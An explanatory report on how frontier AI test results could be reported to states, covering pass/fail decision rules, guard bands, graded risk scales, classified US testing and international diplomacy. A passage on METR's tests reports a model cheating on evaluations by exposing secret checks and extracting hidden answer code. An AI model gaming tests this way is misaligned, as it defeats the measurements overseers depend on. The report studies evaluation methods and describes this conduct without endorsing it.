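# Reporting frontier AI test results to states: pass/fail verdicts, graded levels and full technical reports

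## How a neutral test of a model reaches other states

Developers and government institutes test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Other governments depend largely on what the developer or institute chooses to publish about the results. A neutral international body could instead run the tests and report to many states, including rivals. No such body exists as of December 2026, though political leaders have begun to ask for one.

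A neutral testing body would have to decide how much to report. It could issue a *threshold verdict* that the model is above an agreed line, that it is below the line, or that the test was inconclusive. It could assign a *graded level* on an ordered scale with more than two steps. Or it could provide a *technical report* with methods, scores, uncertainty and examples of the model's behaviour. A more detailed report lets readers check more, but it also lets rivals learn more.

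### The parties

The *developer* builds the model and wants to release it while keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training methods from competitors. A finding of dangerous ability may delay a release, so the developer usually gains from a low score on this kind of test.

The *tested state* is the developer's home country. It wants other states to believe that the model is under control, but it would rather not reveal how far ahead it is or in which areas. It is even more reluctant if its armed forces or intelligence services use a related model.

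The *testing body* runs the tests and reports the results to states. It needs states to believe those results and its tests to work again on next year's model.

*Recipient states* receive the report but have no access to the model. They want to know whether the model threatens them and whether the tested state is keeping its promises. Some also want to know how the model works, for reasons unrelated to safety. If a finding of "above the threshold" would oblige the tested state to pause, a rival has a reason to want that finding and to dispute any other.

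One country can hold two of these roles at once. The United States would be the tested state for an American model and a recipient state for a Chinese one. A government that demands full technical reports on its rivals' models has to consider that it may have to share the same kind of reports on its own models.

### An invented test, from transcript to risk

Suppose the testing body wants to know whether a new model can break into company networks without human help. (The test and all its figures are invented.) States have agreed beforehand on a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which some obligation begins. Here the threshold is "takes over ordinary company networks more often than not". To make this measurable, the body defines it as 50% success on 40 simulated networks. A state could dispute this definition, since a different set of 40 networks might be easier or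 harder.

The 40 networks are *held-out tasks*, meaning the body keeps them secret so that nobody can train a model on them. A model whose training text included the solutions can reproduce them without having the skill, so accidental leaks raise scores. If someone leaked the networks deliberately, the score would more likely fall, because a developer who knew them could train the model to fail on those 40 and leave its ability intact everywhere else.

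A model's test score depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out what the model can do. With a bare instruction, the invented model takes control of 30% of the networks. When the testers give the same model scanning software, more working time and the chance to retry, the figure rises to 56%. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or from inadequate elicitation. Practitioners treat elicitation as a problem of method in its own right. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the first guidance that an international network of testing institutes has agreed. It covers how to improve elicitation over repeated rounds, and how to keep results comparable by considering both the model's run settings and the scoring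 criteria.

The testers run each task ten times, for 400 runs in all. Each run produces a **raw transcript**, which records what the model received, what it wrote, every command and every reply. A reader can see only from the transcript that a "success" came from a password file somebody left on the machine by mistake, or that a "failure" was a crashed server.

A scoring program marks each transcript as a success or failure, which yields **task-by-task scores**. For example, the model might take over network 17 in seven attempts out of ten and network 23 in none. The pattern across tasks can matter as much as the average. If the model takes over nearly every network that runs outdated software and hardly any that run current software, defenders know what to fix first.

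The **overall estimate** is the average over the tasks, 56%, and it needs a statement of uncertainty. Here the method makes a large difference. If the testers treat all 400 runs as independent, the standard error is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 400) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 61%. The whole interval lies above the threshold. But ten attempts on one network resemble one another, and states care about company networks in general, of which these 40 are a sample. That makes the task the right unit. If the success rates of the 40 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.38, the standard error becomes

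0.38 / √40 ≈ 0.06,

and the interval runs from about 44% to 68%, with the threshold inside it. The runs and the score are identical in the two calculations. In the first the model has clearly crossed the line, and in the second nobody can be sure. A state that receives the bare figure of 56% cannot tell which calculation it would have to answer.

Next the testers make a **claim about ability**, that this model can take over ordinary company networks more often than not. This goes beyond the data, because it holds only if the 40 simulations resemble real networks and the testers elicited nearly as much from the model as a capable attacker would. Both assumptions call for caution. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the point that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance,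 either because the scores are inflated or because the test environment differs too much from actual use.

The last step is a **judgement of risk**, for example that releasing the model would put companies in other countries in serious danger. This judgement depends on who could use the model, what safeguards the developer has placed around it, how quickly defenders repair their software, and whether attackers already have something as good. The test measured none of these, so two governments could accept every earlier figure and still disagree about the risk.

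### Where each kind of report cuts the chain

For the invented test, the three kinds of report would look roughly like this:

| Layer of evidence | Threshold verdict | Graded level | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | Withheld | Withheld | Selected excerpts |
| Task-by-task scores | Withheld | Withheld | Given, with the secret tasks described in general terms |
| Overall estimate | Withheld | Withheld | 56%, interval 44% to 68%, with the method |
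| Claim about ability | "Above", "below" or "inconclusive" | Folded into the level | Stated, with its assumptions |
| Judgement of risk | Left to the recipient | For example, level 3 of 5 | Argued for, or left to the recipient |

A threshold verdict goes one step beyond the overall estimate of a model's ability and tells the recipient only whether the model reached the threshold. A graded level on a risk scale requires more interpretation, because the testing body has to weigh safeguards and likely misuse before it can pick a level. Some scales grade ability alone, and these differ from a threshold verdict mainly in having more levels. A technical report stays close to the test results and leaves most of the interpretation to the recipient.

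A graded risk level requires more trust in the testing body than a threshold verdict does, even though the verdict is shorter. A state that receives a risk level has to accept the body's opinion on matters such as the developer's safeguards, about which states can reasonably differ. A threshold verdict includes no such opinion, so the state forms its own view of the risk, though from only one fact. With a full technical report, a state can take the estimate, discard the body's conclusions and do the rest of the reasoning itself.

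### The model's secrets and the tests' secrets

Sending everyone the technical report with all 400 transcripts attached would be best for checking the result, but it would reveal two sets of secrets, each with a different owner.

The model's secrets belong to the developer and the tested state. They include the weights, the training methods and facts that a rival could infer from honest results. A table of task scores, for example, would show a competitor's engineers where the model is strong and where it still fails. *A five-step roadmap* calls, in the same step, for ways to communicate results to many audiences and for evaluations that preserve proprietary information, but it does not explain how to do both.

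The testing body owns the sensitive material in its tests. A test of biological weapons knowledge may contain answers that would help someone build a weapon, and a record of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Canada's AI safety institute has set out what evaluators should share, in what AISI describes as a case for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Under this approach, evaluators should state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets and what they have learned about defeating safeguards.

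The Canadian institute gives two reasons for withholding material, misuse and data contamination, and they apply to different readers. Hazardous material is dangerous to share with anyone who would misuse it, but a harmless held-out task loses its value only when a developer can train on it. A state with no frontier developer could therefore in principle read the harmless tasks with little risk of contamination, provided it did not leak them, while a rival state with a competing laboratory could not.

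The two sets of information are hard to separate in practice because the same files contain both. The transcript of a successful attack on network 17 contains the text of a secret task, a working method of intrusion and a detailed record of the model's approach. Removing the task protects the testing body but does little to protect the developer.

Wherever the test runs, it also exposes one party's secrets to the other before anyone has written a report. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer could record the tasks as they arrive. If the testing body uses its own machines, the developer has to give it the weights.

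### Where matters stand

Much government testing now depends on voluntary agreements between developers and national institutes. According to *A five-step roadmap*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order establishing a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models. When an American institute tests an American model, the United States is both the tester and the tested state, and other states have no right to receive the results.

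The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not on AISI's list of members. The network agrees on guidance about methods, and its members have tried joint tests, but its stated focus is the science of evaluation. Requiring members to report their results to one another would go beyond that work, and reporting them to China is a more distant prospect still.

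A group of political leaders has asked for something closer to a neutral testing body. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. They want developers to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks (Hindustan Times, 2026). They also ask UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

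An institution that convenes governments when a model reaches a threshold needs at least a threshold verdict that those governments believe. Verification may require much more. The leaders did not choose between the kinds of report, and could hardly have done so yet, because the call sets no technical thresholds, creates no agency and binds nobody. Published treaty drafts go further and include a clause on reporting test results. The larger difficulty is that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list of signatories, according to the Hindustan Times. Without the United States and China, the scheme would have many recipient states but few of the models they most want to know about.

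The United States and China have a separate, much narrower channel. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a line of communication for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what Washington expected from the next stage. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he spoke of exchanging best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and of a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He did not mention exchanging test results, let alone having a neutral party test both countries' models, so the two governments could compare methods without either learning how the other's best model scored.

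Even the warning channel lacks a definition that a capability threshold would also need. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an "incident", and suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as possible examples. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump's position gives little reason to disagree with Chan. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump declaring American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI.

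The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in mid-November, and the public results include no arrangement for testing models. According to the Chinese account reported in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

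The formal dialogue was to follow later in the month. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had agreed to meet on 27 November. It is unclear whether they met that day or discussed Abiri's subject.

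## Threshold verdicts: turning a score into pass or fail

In the invented cyber test, the model took control of 56% of the simulated networks, and the threshold was 50%. Although the score appears to be clearly above the threshold, the testing body can declare it so only if states have already set a rule for deciding. Measurement laboratories have worked out such rules in detail, because a reading near a legal limit can decide whether a shop may keep using its scales or a driver gets a fine.

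### The decision rule and the guard band

Testing and calibration laboratories work to an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, quotes the standard's clauses on verdicts. The standard defines a *decision rule* as a rule describing how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it declares that something meets a requirement. The laboratory must agree the rule with its customer, document the rule's risk of wrong verdicts, and name the rule in its report unless the requirement already contains one.

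The rule "clear every model that scores under 50%" is incomplete because it doesn't account for uncertainty. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation service, explains why acceptance criteria like this cannot define a valid decision rule. Laboratories often compare a reading directly with the limit, a practice called simple acceptance, but they usually check first that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose.

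Any rule can give a wrong verdict in two ways. A *false clearance* is a verdict of "below" on a model that is over the line, and a *false alarm* is a verdict of "above" on a model that is under it. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an edition of the metrologists' joint guide JCGM 106, puts the chance of a wrong verdict under simple acceptance at up to 50% when the reading falls at the limit, because half of the plausible true values then lie on each side.

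The usual remedy is a *guard band*, a margin between the limit and the reading at which the verdict changes. A guard band makes one of the two errors rarer and the other more common, so someone has to choose which error to guard against. Police speed checks guard against false alarms. In the guide's example, where the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, police need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding. Engineers who check manufactured parts usually guard against false clearance. Under their default rule, a part passes only if its measurement is inside the limit by at least twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the chance that a passed part is out of tolerance to 2.3% or less.

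Recipient states would want the engineers' rule, which clears a model only when it is well under the line, while the tested state would want the rule for speeding drivers. The metrologists leave this choice open because they regard the limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error. For AI models, that decision falls to the states that negotiate the treaty. They have to make it before the test because, as ILAC points out, the same reading can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wider one.

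The verdict on the invented 56% score depends on these choices. Suppose the body requires a score to be at least 1.645 standard errors from the line for a verdict of "above" or "below", so that a model exactly at the line has about a 5% chance of each wrong verdict. If the testers treat the 400 runs as independent, the margin is about 4 points and 56% counts as "above". If they treat only the 40 networks as independent, the margin is about 10 points. The model would then need 60% for "above" or 40% for "below", so 56% is inconclusive.

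The margin can depend on the error of each test or be the same for all tests. If it grows with a test's error, the developer's incentives depend on which mistake the rule guards against. When the rule guards against wrongly clearing a model, an imprecise test makes the model harder to clear, so the developer has a reason to help the testers measure precisely. The developer gains from an imprecise test if the rule guards against false alarms instead. Sports anti-doping rules avoid this problem by using a standard margin for all laboratories, calculated from an agreed maximum uncertainty. A treaty could do the same and disallow verdicts from any test whose uncertainty exceeds that maximum.

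### A worked example with 100 tasks

A simpler test has 100 independent tasks, each attempted once. A model meets the threshold if its true success rate is 50% or more. The testing body will declare a model "below" only if a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score that low less than 5% of the time.

The number of successes, X, then follows a binomial distribution, the same as the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin:

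P(X ≤ 41) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.5¹⁰⁰, summed over k = 0 to 41, ≈ 0.044.

With 42 successes allowed, the probability would be 6.7%, which is too high. So the body declares "below" at 41 successes or fewer, and the guard band is 9 points wide. A model further above the threshold is less likely to be wrongly declared "below", with a chance of about 0.3% at a true rate of 55%.

This protection means that the body sometimes fails to clear models that are really under the line. If the true rate is 40%, the chance of 41 successes or fewer is about 62%, so the body fails to clear such a model nearly four times in ten. With the engineers' wider margin of two standard errors (10 points here), the cut-off falls to 40 successes and the chance of clearance falls to 54%.

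The body can guard against false "above" verdicts in the same way, by declaring "above" only at 59 or more successes. Scores from 42 to 58 are then inconclusive.

| True success rate | "Below" (0–41) | Inconclusive (42–58) | "Above" (59–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 62% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 4% | 91% | 4% |
| 60% | under 0.1% | 38% | 62% |
| 70% | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

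Such a test separates very capable models from weak ones but is little help in judging those in between. To have a nine in ten chance of clearing a model that solves 40% of tasks, with the same protection against false clearance, the body would need to expand the test to about 220 independent tasks. Writing that many held-out tasks would be expensive.

The 4.4% is the chance that a model at the threshold gets cleared, but a recipient state wants to know how likely it is that a cleared model is really over the threshold. That also depends on which models are tested. If half of them have a true rate of 40% and half have 50%, about 7% of the cleared models are over the threshold. If nine in ten have 50% and the rest have 40%, the share rises to 39% under the same rule. OIML notes that wrong verdicts on factory products are more common when many of the products lie close to the limit. AI models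 might well cluster there too, if developers know the threshold and train a model until it seems to be just under it.

### What related tasks do to the figures

The calculation assumed that a model that succeeds on one task is no more or less likely to succeed on the next. This is seldom true of real test suites. For example, ten tasks may rely on the same flaw in the same web server, and a model that can exploit the flaw will tend to solve all ten.

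Suppose the 100 tasks fall into 20 groups of five similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average then grows by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2,

which leaves the 100 tasks with about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error at the threshold rises from 5 points to 7.4. In the extreme case, a model solves either all five tasks in a group or none of them, and the test really consists of 20 tasks. (The middle row of the table uses a normal approximation. The other two rows are exact.)

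| Relation between tasks | False clearance at 50% true rate, with the cut-off left at 41 | Cut-off that keeps it under 5% | Chance of clearing a 40% model with that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.4% | 41 | 62% |
| Groups of five, correlation 0.3 | about 13% | 37 | about 37% |
| Groups of five, all or nothing | 25% | 25 | 13% |

A testing body that ignores the groups would promise states an error below 5%, but the actual error would be 13% or 25%. If it corrects for the groups, the error stays below 5%, but it hardly ever clears a model at 40%. Adding more tasks from the same 20 groups would help little, because the test lacks variety. A state told only "below" cannot tell which row it is in. At a minimum, the decision rule that states agree on should specify how testers group the tasks and calculate the standard error.

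### One model, three scores

A guard band covers only the errors included in the uncertainty estimate. The metrologists' guide assumes that the quantity being measured has an essentially unique true value and that the laboratory has already corrected for every important systematic effect. The first assumption roughly holds for the length of a steel block, but a model's success rate depends on elicitation and on what the testers count as a success.

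METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same software. In some attempts, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed a task's secret checks. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

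METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also worked out what would happen if it left them out or counted them as successes. Set against an invented threshold of 40 hours, its figures give these verdicts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
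| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Above |

The estimate grows more than twentyfold across the rows, although the model and the recorded attempts are the same. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks. A guard band would make the verdicts more cautious but still not reliable. The first interval just reaches the 40-hour threshold, the second extends far to either side of it, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR concluded that none of the figures robustly measured the model's capabilities.

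Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a defect. Marking it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Marking it as a success credits the model with programming work it avoided. If testers exclude these attempts, they lose all their data on several of the most informative long tasks. The best choice also depends on the danger being tested. A model that breaks into the scoring program has given some evidence of its ability to break into programs, so the case for counting some of these attempts is stronger for a cyber threshold than for a software engineering one. States could agree on a scoring rule beforehand, but they would have to foresee how models might cheat. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful laboratories using the same rule could still get different results.

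METR still reached a conclusion about a threshold. Based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it did not believe that the model met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The full post includes information that a verdict of "below" alone would have omitted. It shows that the conclusion rests partly on the developer's figures and hardly at all on the test METR had set out to run. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

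An accredited laboratory would have to disclose more than a bare verdict for a model near the threshold. One of the clauses ILAC quotes requires the laboratory to state the measurement uncertainty, where applicable, if it affects whether the item meets the limit.

### Why a verdict needs a third outcome

A test that can end only in "above" or "below" forces the testing body to guess when the evidence is poor. In the 100-task example, a model exactly at the line lands in the inconclusive zone 91% of the time. Whichever verdict the body gives in those cases, states will read a weak result as a strong one. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures show that the same problem can arise with plenty of data, because the testers could not decide what to count.

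Measurement guidance allows such outcomes. OIML lists a further measurement as an alternative to accepting or rejecting an item. In one of its examples, a screening test for a banned growth hormone in farm animals, a high reading marks a sample as suspect and leads to a second, confirming procedure. ILAC describes verdicts with four outcomes, in which "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" cover the readings inside the guard band on either side of the limit. For states, one middle outcome is probably better than two, because a tested state could report a "conditional pass" as a pass.

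The treaty also has to attach a consequence to "inconclusive". If it has none, a developer whose model is near the threshold benefits from a poor test and can cause one by limiting the testers' time or access. If the consequence is the same as for "above", the third outcome only makes the threshold stricter and will restrict many harmless models. A temporary obligation seems the best compromise, such as holding back the release for a fixed number of weeks while the body runs new tasks. The rule would also have to limit the number of attempts, since a model tested often enough will eventually pass by luck.

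Verdicts are hard to read mainly because similar-sounding statements can mean different things. In the 100-task example, "shown to be below the threshold" means 41 successes or fewer, while the much weaker "not shown to exceed the threshold" means 58 or fewer. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would get the weaker verdict 96% of the time, and one at 55% would get it about three times in four. A press release that changed "not shown to exceed" to "below" would therefore wrongly report most such models as below the threshold.

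"Safe" goes further than either, and no score on this test supports it. A model cleared with a true success rate of 40% still takes control of two in five networks of the kind tested. The verdict covers one ability under one form of elicitation, not how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything. METR also concentrated on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do rather than what it was inclined to do. A columnist in Semafor's *View* sees little expectation that anyone can truly certify an AI model as safe, because the technology is used in every industry and safety tests are based on past mistakes. A testing body would do well to keep the word out of its verdicts.

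### The case for verdicts

Despite all these weaknesses, a bare verdict has considerable advantages. The first is that it reveals little. One of three possible outcomes carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, which is almost useless to a rival's engineers. They don't learn which networks the model took over or how, and the testers' tasks stay secret. A long series of verdicts on successive versions reveals more. A state whose intelligence services use a related model might accept a test reported this way and refuse any other.

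The stronger argument for a threshold verdict is that states do their arguing before the test, when nobody knows whose model will fail, and the result then leads directly to an agreed consequence. A treaty obligation is yes or no, because a developer either has to pause or does not. If states receive a long technical report instead, each government will turn it into a yes or a no in the way that suits it. A rival would quote the top of the interval, and the tested state would quote the bottom.

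This works only if states have agreed on the rule, which they can do without seeing the tasks. A statement such as "below means 41 successes or fewer out of 100, with cheating counted as failure" reveals nothing about any network or method of attack. It does show developers where the threshold is, and they may aim just under it, as in the example where 39% of the cleared models were above the threshold. But a recipient state that knows neither the threshold nor the error rates cannot tell what "below" means and has little reason to accept that verdict from a rival.

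### Executive Order 14409

The United States has a threshold verdict of this kind but keeps the threshold secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

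Crossing the threshold has mild consequences. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give it access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence. "Covered" therefore means that the government would like to see the model first, and does not imply that anyone should withhold it.

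The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, in consultation with other officials. The phrase could refer to determining the threshold, which the order mentions in the previous sentence, or to designating a particular model. IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, reads it as the power to decide which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both powers. The order doesn't mention error rates, an inconclusive outcome or a way to appeal. Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot know whether it includes any of these.

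The White House completed the framework by its deadline in early August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and observers had expected to see the framework's details. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported from three unnamed sources that the White House had no plan to publish it, which left American allies outside the process to guess at its contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing other unnamed sources, reported that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for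 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The order gives no reason for the secrecy, and neither does an official's statement to Axios that the unclassified status of something "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The reasons in circulation come from outside the government. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that detailed benchmarks for attack skills could guide malicious actors who want to evaluate or improve their own systems. Semafor's columnist sees the review mainly as a head start for the government on new offensive and defensive abilities, which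 it would want to keep private anyway. These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but much weaker reasons to hide the definition of a covered model or the rule for deciding.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a similar position. It accepts that some details of the tests should stay classified, but sees no justification for keeping the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria secret. It argues mainly that an evaluation exists to give the public a second opinion on the developer's claims, which a hidden evaluation cannot do. People may suspect favouritism whether the government lets a model through or holds it back. Cato also fears that the voluntary arrangement could become as prescriptive as a licence.

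The Federation of American Scientists objects that, on its reading, the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, and no qualified outsider could catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres take no money from the developers, and they already have secure facilities and staff. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. This might satisfy an American company that doubts the NSA's judgement, but it would do little to reassure the Chinese government, because the assessors would still depend for funding on the state whose models they assess.

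Others want more of the process in the open. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) recalls that for decades the United States published export control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while it kept its methods of assessment classified. Companies could see whether the rules applied to them. The precedent shows that a public threshold can coexist with secret tests, though a measure of cyber ability is harder to write down than a key length. The dispute has also reached the courts. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies on 3 September. A few days later, a coalition from the left and the right called for publication, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent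 advantage*.

The American scheme gives other states less than a threshold verdict. The order does not provide for telling them which models are covered, and Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. They may also lose a public source of information. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, said officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implements the order.

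## Graded risk levels

The American threshold is secret, but AI developers publish the levels they assign to their own models. They designed these scales to guide their own decisions, not to inform rival states, but the scales are still the best available evidence of how graded reporting works in practice.

### The parts of a scale

A scale needs ordered steps, a written criterion for each step, a way to match evidence to the criteria, and a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two named steps for each field. A model is "High" if its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is "Critical" if it brings a meaningful risk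 of a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Under the written criteria for cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

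Nobody can measure such a criterion directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the step. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, and judges whether the model has reached the step. Under the framework, OpenAI tends towards caution in doubtful cases. It treats test results as a lower bound on ability and starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to reach a step, without waiting for a formal finding.

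An earlier edition also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its operations. A level is of little use unless someone acts differently when a model reaches it.

### One model on two scales

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a web page summarising the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. It used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes to company policies. Since May 2026, a model has met CB-2 only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development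 of a new weapon.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets lower alert thresholds to warn testers before a model reaches one of these levels. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, published a framework in July 2025 that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, each with its own response. Developers can deploy a green-zone model routinely while monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red-zone model calls for suspending development, deployment or both.

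OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, shows how poorly these steps line up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. For the biological rating, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and set the thresholds from the performance of human experts:

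| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some dangerous requests, so it may score low because it refuses tasks it could do. The company therefore counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound on its capabilities. This adjustment raises the number of thresholds Astra passes from two to three, out of four.

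On these results, a careful assessor could put Astra at CB-1 or below it. High requires that a model help novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. CB-1 also includes deploying the weapon, and its summary gives no baseline year. Only the tacit-knowledge test has questions on every stage from the first idea to release of the weapon, and Astra's result on that test depends on how one counts refusals.

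The upper levels of the two scales differ more. A later model that enabled an ordinary expert to create a dangerous new pathogen, but could not do the work of the world's best specialists, would be Critical on OpenAI's scale and still below CB-2. Astra's cyber rating has no counterpart on the CB scale, which covers only chemical and biological weapons.

The same rank on two scales can also lead to different treatment. OpenAI released Astra at the top level of its scale, with extra safeguards and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. That resembles the Shanghai framework's response to yellow, not red. A government that treated the top levels of the two scales as equivalent would expect a suspension that OpenAI did not intend. An international testing body could not reliably convert developers' levels, so it would have to grade every model on a single scale of its own.

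### A level under uncertainty

Astra's cyber rating changed within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It had preliminary test results and expert assessments, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The level was still provisional on 18 August, but OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its strictest security requirements already applied to Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra the first Critical model.

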